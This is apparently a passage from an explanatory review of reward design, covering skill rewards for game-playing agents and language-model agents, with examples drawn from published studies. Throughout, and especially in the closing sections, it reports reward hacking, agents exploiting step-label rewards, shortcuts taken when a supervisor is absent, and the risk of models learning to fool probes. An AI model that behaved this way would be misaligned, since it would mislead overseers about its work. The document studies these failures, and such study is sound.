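The argument may not apply to every kind of agent. The forum discussion *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of training methods. The case for this is clearest for an agent that simulates possible plans and scores them with the reward function itself, because the function then directly determines what the agent does.

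Many planning agents use a learned value function. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that this function approximates the reward in familiar situations but can differ from it in new ones. He compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned values are against taking it, even though the drug would be rewarding. Training can correct the value function after a plan produces an unexpected reward, but by then the agent has carried out the plan.

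If Turner is right, doubling the weight on a rescue reward makes training more strongly reinforce whatever the submarine was doing before it earned the reward, rather than doubling the submarine's desire to rescue divers.

Turner's argument applies at least as much to the task reward. A game score that arrives hundreds of steps after a useful action could strengthen many irrelevant habits, while a reward that arrives as soon as the submarine picks up a diver could strengthen fewer. The argument is therefore compatible with using skill rewards to train an agent, but it undermines the assumption that the rewards' names describe the agent's goals.

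### Finding a departure skill by skill

Separate rewards also give engineers a separate measurement of each skill. Suppose a version of Seaquest shows a warning light whenever oxygen is low, and the agent has learned to respond to the light instead of the oxygen bar. In ordinary games, it surfaces on 95% of the occasions when it should. When an engineer turns off the light, that figure falls to 10%, but the agent still picks up 80% of the divers within reach, as before. The fault must be specific to surfacing. The game score would also fall, but the engineer could not tell from it which skill had failed.

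The engineer has to count successes per opportunity. A submarine that runs out of air has less time to rescue divers, so total rescues would fall even if the rescue skill still worked perfectly.

The test works because it separates the skill from its cue. With the light on, the submarine would earn its usual surfacing reward and nobody would notice a problem. Similarly, no number of CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end would show whether an agent was looking for the coin.

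Separate measurements do not help if the reward function is wrong. The arm that flipped the brick would get a high grasping score in any test that used the faulty height measurement. Engineers still need an independent check, such as a sensor that detects whether the fingers are holding the brick.

Engineers can test only for cues they suspect. Three skills with five suspected cues each require 15 tests, and any other cue will go undetected. Delfosse's team did not know that Pong's opponent followed the ball until they read the decision tree. An engineer can use skill rewards to find where a failure occurs, and a readable policy to get ideas about what to change in the next test.

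### Focused skills

Another approach is to limit what an agent may change while it carries out a skill. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, divide the environment into variables, such as the agent's position, the number of resources it has collected and whether each plant is intact. Each skill has target variables that it should control, and it loses reward for changing any others:

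skill reward = reward for controlling the target variables − penalty for changes to other variables

The penalty is based on how the environment has changed since the skill began, so a skill for collecting a resource loses reward if it also destroys a plant.

The researchers tested this in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to collect resources without trampling plants. In another, it had to fetch treasure from a patch of mud and leave fewer than five muddy squares behind. The agents first learned 16 skills without a task, then learned to use them for a task reward that deliberately left out the damage. Agents with focused skills still avoided the damage, while agents with other skills earned the incomplete reward but failed the real task.

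DUSDi, an earlier method included in the comparison, tries to make side effects independent of which skill the agent chooses, but this does not necessarily prevent them. If every skill for moving a robot arm knocks over the same cup of coffee, the spill gives no information about which skill the robot used, so DUSDi does not penalise it. Focused skills lose reward for the spill itself. When the researchers set this penalty to zero in the mud world, the agents could no longer complete the task.

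A similar penalty might have discouraged Popov's arm from flipping the brick, but only if the designer had listed the brick's orientation as a variable in advance and decided that a grasp should not change it. In Seaquest, surfacing changes the submarine's depth as well as its oxygen, so penalising changes to every variable except oxygen would discourage the skill.

The penalty can also add behaviour that a skill's name doesn't mention. The agents often collected an object and then walked back to where they had started, because their position was not a target variable. Someone who asked only for "collect treasure" might not expect the agent to walk back.

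Focused skills mainly address unwanted effects and do little about misleading cues. For example, a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin changes only its own position, so there is no unwanted effect to penalise. In the experiments, the agents stored a separate estimate for each situation, and the researchers supplied the variables. The agents discovered their own skills for controlling those variables, so the results do not show how well the penalty would work with skills that people name and define.

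### Whether more rewards create more openings

A positive skill reward lets an agent earn reward without completing the task, as with the repeated bonus that made finishing less rewarding than continuing to collect it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help achieve it. Most skill rewards belong to the second group. Grasping a brick is useful because it leads to stacking, but the agent earns the grasping reward whether or not it stacks the brick.

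However, too few rewards can leave an agent unable to learn. Popov and colleagues compared four sets of rewards for an arm that always started with both bricks on the table:

| Rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| Stacking only | Did not learn the task |
| Grasping and stacking | Slowly learned to grasp |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp sooner, but not to stack |
| The same three, plus rewards for getting closer | Learned the full task |

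The arm also learned to stack in every run without the extra rewards when the researchers started each attempt at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller. It needed about a million steps, compared with just under ten million with ordinary starts and the full set of rewards. With this method, the arm had no extra rewards to exploit, but the researchers first needed a controller or a person who could do the task.

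Sometimes adding another reward removes a loophole. Delfosse and colleagues trained an agent to ski between pairs of flags in an Atari game. Their first extra reward depended on the skier's distance from the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. With guidance of this kind, agents averaged −6,530 points, compared with −23,004 without it and −4,336 for humans. In Kangaroo, where agents tend to punch monkeys for points, an extra reward for moving towards the baby was enough for the agent to complete the level.

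Penalties can also close loopholes, but they may create others. For example, the penalty for falling led MacGlashan's two-legged robot to stand still. Some problems may appear only when rewards are combined, and NetHack agents learned to hallucinate an Oracle only after the researchers used two rewards together. Five rewards form 10 pairs, and the 18 style rewards in Sony's *Horizon Forbidden West* agent form 153, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

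None of these experiments added skill rewards one at a time and counted the exploits that agents found. Popov's comparison comes closest, but it measured how well the arm learned. The evidence therefore doesn't show that using more rewards, or fewer, is generally better. The risk depends on whether an agent can earn each reward without doing what the designer wanted. A designer who adds a reward to fix a fault has to retest the old skills as well as test the new one.

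## Skill rewards for language-model agents

Designers also add skill rewards when they train language models to act over many steps, for example to book a flight or find objects in a simulated house. The agent's situation is described in text that includes the instructions and everything that has happened so far, and the agent acts by writing text, such as a command or a request to a search tool. The task reward often arrives only at the end, when a program checks whether the agent succeeded, so a designer may add rewards for steps along the way, such as making a plan or recovering from a mistake. The model can label these steps in its output, though it can write a label without taking the step.

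### Other meanings of "skill"

In much work from 2026, a skill is a text that an agent reads, not a behaviour that a reward reinforces. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a library of such texts. Each consists of a strategy and a description of the situations it suits. The agent searches the library, and the strategy it picks becomes part of its prompt. A person can read and edit these texts, but putting one in a prompt does not reward anything.

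"Skill" can also mean instructions for a language model that grades other models' work. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a skill is a set of grading principles and a procedure for applying them, written once for each subject area.

### Rewards for tagged steps

In *RLVMR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to the skill rewards used in games. They argue that training on final success alone often reinforces flawed or inefficient reasoning that happens to succeed. Their agent tags its steps, for example as planning, exploring or reflecting. A rule-based program rewards actions that help solve the problem, and training combines these rewards with the reward for completing the task.

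Suppose a language-model agent must put a clean mug on the desk. It earns a reward of 0.1 for planning if the attempt later succeeds, 0.1 for exploring if it looks in a new place, and 0.1 for reflecting if its next action corrects a failed one.

| What the agent does | Tag | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to find a mug, wash it and take it to the desk | Planning | 0.1 |
| Opens the left cupboard, which is empty | Exploring | 0.1 |
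| Opens the left cupboard again | Exploring | 0 |
| Opens the right cupboard and takes a mug | Exploring | 0.1 |
| Tries to wash the mug at the stove and fails | None | 0 |
| Notes that washing needs a sink, and washes the mug there | Reflecting | 0.1 |
| Puts the mug on the desk | None | 1 (task reward) |

Without the rules, the agent would receive only the reward of 1 at the end. *VICT* (2026) points out that training usually assigns such a reward to every action in the attempt, so it would reinforce looking in the left cupboard a second time as much as going to the sink.

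The rules have to check more than the tags. If the word "reflecting" were enough to earn 0.1, the agent could write it and then try the stove again. Checking the next action prevents this, but the agent could still fail at the stove on purpose and then correct itself. Doing this eleven times would earn 1.1, which is more than the reward for completing the task.

Zhang and colleagues tested their agent on ScienceWorld, a simulation of elementary science problems, and ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. *DPEPO* (2026), which uses RLVMR as a baseline, notes that ALFWorld gives a reward only for final success or failure. RLVMR's agent, built on a model with 7 billion parameters, succeeded in 83.6% of tasks in the hardest unseen group. It also took fewer redundant actions and recovered better from errors. These results measure performance and do not show whether the tags help people predict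 the agent's behaviour, though Zhang and colleagues call the agents more interpretable.

### Separate rewards for choosing, using and writing skill texts

Skill1 has skill texts, but it also rewards the agent separately for three named steps. The agent ranks the texts that its search returns and uses the top one to attempt the task. It then writes a new text about what it did. With r equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rewards are:

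reward for acting = r

reward for ranking = agreement between the agent's ranking and the texts' track records

reward for writing = r − best track record among the texts found

A text's track record, U, is a running average of the results of attempts in which the search returned that text. After each such attempt, the program replaces U with (1 − α)U + αr, where r is the latest result and α sets how much it counts.

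In an invented example, the search returns texts A, B and C, with track records of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The agent ranks them B, A, C, so it uses B. The ranking measure gives most weight to the top places. If the track records serve as relevance scores, this order receives about 0.92, compared with 1 for A, B, C.

| Part of the agent's output | Reward if the task succeeds | Reward if the task fails |
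|---|---|---|
| Search request and actions | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking of the texts | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| New skill text | 0.1 | −0.9 |

Skill1 trains each part of the output on its own reward instead of adding these numbers into one reward for the whole attempt, so a poor ranking can score badly even when the task succeeds. It trains the actions and the new text with GRPO, which makes several attempts at each task (16 here) and reinforces those that do better than the group's average.

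The name of the writing reward is misleading, because the reward depends only on the result and the old track records. The program could calculate the 0.1 before the agent writes anything, so a careful summary and a useless one would earn the same. Shi and colleagues explain that the ideal reward would measure whether the new text improves later attempts, but that this information isn't available yet. An engineer who saw high writing rewards in a log could conclude that the agent was beating its library's record, but not that it was writing good advice.

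The track records also need to be read with caution, because a skill's record can rise even when the agent didn't use it. After a success with α at 0.1, A rises to 0.91, B to 0.64 and C to 0.37, although the agent used only B. Shi and colleagues take the search returning all three as evidence that they suit the same kind of task.

Skill1 succeeded in 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 94.9% for the best earlier agent and 77.6% for the same language model trained by GRPO without a library. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 82.9%, 82.3% and 66.1%. Skill1's lead over plain GRPO could come from the library, the separate rewards or both. Removing any one of the three reward signals made the agent worse at choosing, using and writing texts, which is better evidence that the separate rewards help. These results don't show whether a person could direct the agent by editing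 its library.

### Scoring qualities with written criteria

A program can check whether a mug is on a desk, but not whether an answer is clear or helpful. Designers often use another language model to judge such qualities. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this judge a written procedure and a collection of resources, including criteria, reference answers, checklists and tools for running code. The judge selects the criteria that apply and opens only the resources it needs. It records an observation and an assessment for each criterion, then writes a final decision, which a program converts into the reward.

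Suppose a user asks for a three-sentence summary that names its source. The judge might record that the answer has three sentences but names no source, then give it a score of 4 out of 10. An engineer who wonders why the score is low can look at the record.

This procedure raised one language model's average score from 83.9 to 86.2 on three benchmarks that test how well judges evaluate answers. Adding resources for individual examples, such as constraints specific to a question, raised the average to 89.1. Pasting general resources into the prompt lowered the original average to 81.0, so the judge seems to benefit from the procedure and not just from more information.

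The gain was smaller when Chen and colleagues used the judge's scores to train a model to follow instructions. That model averaged 45.9 on three tests, compared with 44.7 for VerIF, the most similar earlier method. The two tied on one test.

These experiments measured performance, not whether the records helped anyone find a fault or change a model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues describe the reward as traceable to the evidence, but the program reads it from the judge's final decision and does not calculate it from the separate assessments. So a judge could record that the source is missing and still award 9 out of 10. The model in training receives only the final reward.

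Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, make the link exact. Their reward is a weighted sum of ten named qualities, among them helpfulness, truthfulness and safety:

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

One network estimates the scores, c, and another sets the weights to suit the user's request. A person can therefore calculate how much truthfulness contributed to a reward. The researchers compared the first network's scores for each quality with labels from a GPT-4o-based judge, and found that the scores improved faster when they chose the most informative labels to collect. This tested whether the scores matched their names. The researchers did not use the reward to train a language model, so they did not test whether a trained model would acquire the qualities.

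### Reading the reward from a model's internal features

A language model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't express, such as how likely a claim is to be false. A probe is a small network trained to detect this information. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to make fewer false claims.

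One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. When the estimate is high, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. A further probe, one for retractions and another for corrections, then grades the response:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

Because the terms are multiplied, a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on another. A correction with a probe score of 0.9 gets no reward if it is off topic. The original Gemma model scores legibility and relevance.

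The probes were trained on the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Using the trained probes to calculate rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for querying Gemini each time.

The whole system reduced false claims by 58%. For each flagged claim, it generated 32 responses and used the probes to choose one. Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 points came from fixing or retracting claims, and 35 from inserting these changes while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. When changes weren't inserted during writing, the reduction was 31%, about what the untrained model achieved with monitoring and inserted changes.

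The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not avoid errors by saying less. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the main evaluation, so some of its mistakes could have affected both. Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

Probes were also tested as a way to inspect the trained model's answers for false claims. Of the claims they flagged, 85% were false, but an overseer who relied on them would catch only 56% of the false claims.

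Rewarding a model for its probe scores could teach it to fool the probes, which would make them useless for inspection. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could not change the internal activity being read. Responses selected using the probes were about equally good when the probes read the trained model instead, which suggests that it had not learned to evade them. The researchers warn that further training might change this. They did not test whether people could use the probes to find faults or whether changing a weight after training would redirect the model.

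### Saying the right words without doing the work

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small grid worlds for language models. Every world has a visible reward, and some also have a different, hidden score for what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent receives a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the intended direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps.

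After 36 steps of one attempt, GPT-5-mini began stepping on and off an arrow tile. Its written reasoning included a remark that it had been going back and forth, but it kept doing so. A reward for reflective remarks would have reinforced this one even though the agent didn't change its behavior.

The researchers had not told the models what the task was, so some failures may have come from misunderstanding it. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. This was still less than half the 48.42 that a related reasoning model achieved without the instruction.

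Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward. The models scored poorly on both measures before training, and the table shows their approximate scores afterward. It includes scores for Absent Supervisor, a world where a shortcut carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present.

| World and model size | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion parameters | 22 | 0 |
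| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |

The 14-billion-parameter runs in these two worlds stopped early because of their cost. In both worlds, the agents settled on the easy reward before discovering the intended behaviour.

In tests that included Absent Supervisor, the researchers tried giving credit to individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt, letting the agent see ten past steps instead of two, and adding a bonus for varied output. None of these solved the problem. The prompt made the agent explore more at first, but the agent took the shortcut once it found it. Crediting individual steps could not help because the agent never tried the safe route, so training had no better behavior to reinforce.

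A good hidden score can also mislead. In a test of whether agents avoid being shut down, one model scored 41.27, about the highest possible. It had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

Rewards for reasoning and for written criteria have similar faults. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models trained on mathematics exploited the reward by adding many correct but unnecessary steps, without getting more answers right. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that language models used as judges can accept wrong answers that contain certain patterns, and that models in training learn to exploit this. Fixed rules instead rejected correct answers in unfamiliar formats.

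In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues look for this problem by training a model with one judge and evaluating it with a panel of three others. If the training judge marks a criterion as met and the panel does not, the model may have learned to satisfy the judge rather than meet the criterion.

### Rewarding what a step achieves

Many proposed remedies reward the result of a step instead of its label. *Reflect-R1* (2026), a system for answering questions about long videos, shows why a system might check both. It rewards correct tags, thoughts of a suitable length and valid requests to tools. The length rule discourages guessing, but a model could satisfy it with padding. The designers expected that the model might collect tool rewards by relying on the system's fallback settings, so the program also checks what each request returned.

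Some named steps are easier to verify. *LongRLVR* adds a reward for selecting the right information from a long text before answering. A program can compare the selected information with the correct passages, so the model has little chance of earning the reward through wording alone. With this reward, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.90 on one question-answering test, compared with 73.17 when rewarded only for the final answer.

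Another option is to reward good reasoning only when the final result is correct. The survey lists a method that does this for computer code, which can be tested by running it. A convincing explanation of broken code then earns no reward, but unnecessary steps in a successful attempt can still earn rewards.

*VICT* links rewards to the separate checks that make up the final test. For a flight booking, the checks might be whether the agent completed the booking, stayed within budget and chose the right route. A step earns credit only if the program can trace evidence from it to one of the checks. Choosing a flight under the price limit would earn credit for the budget check, while writing "I should double-check the budget" would not. But a useful thought may earn no credit because it leaves no evidence of its own, even if it caused the agent to choose the cheaper flight.

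*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* proposes testing whether such a thought helped by deleting or replacing it and letting a frozen model continue from there. Suppose 8 of 10 continuations succeed with the budget reminder and 5 of 10 succeed without it. The reminder's estimated contribution is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If 8 succeed either way, its estimated contribution is zero, even if it sounds useful. The extra continuations take computing time, and the estimate applies to the frozen model, which may differ from the agent in training.

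*ViStep-RL* (2026) applies a similar test to subgoals, crediting an action for every subgoal that the program could not have verified without it. This can make a reward log harder to read. Suppose an online order counts only after the agent signs in, but the agent fills the basket first. Signing in then earns the credit for both subgoals, and an engineer who sees no reward for filling the basket might wrongly conclude that the agent never filled it.

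Designers can also penalise bad steps, which are often easier to detect than useful ones. *RLVP* (2026) combines such penalties with a reward for the outcome. Its agents almost never broke the rules and still completed most tasks, whereas agents trained on the outcome alone broke a rule in nearly every attempt. However, penalties alone can teach an agent to do nothing.
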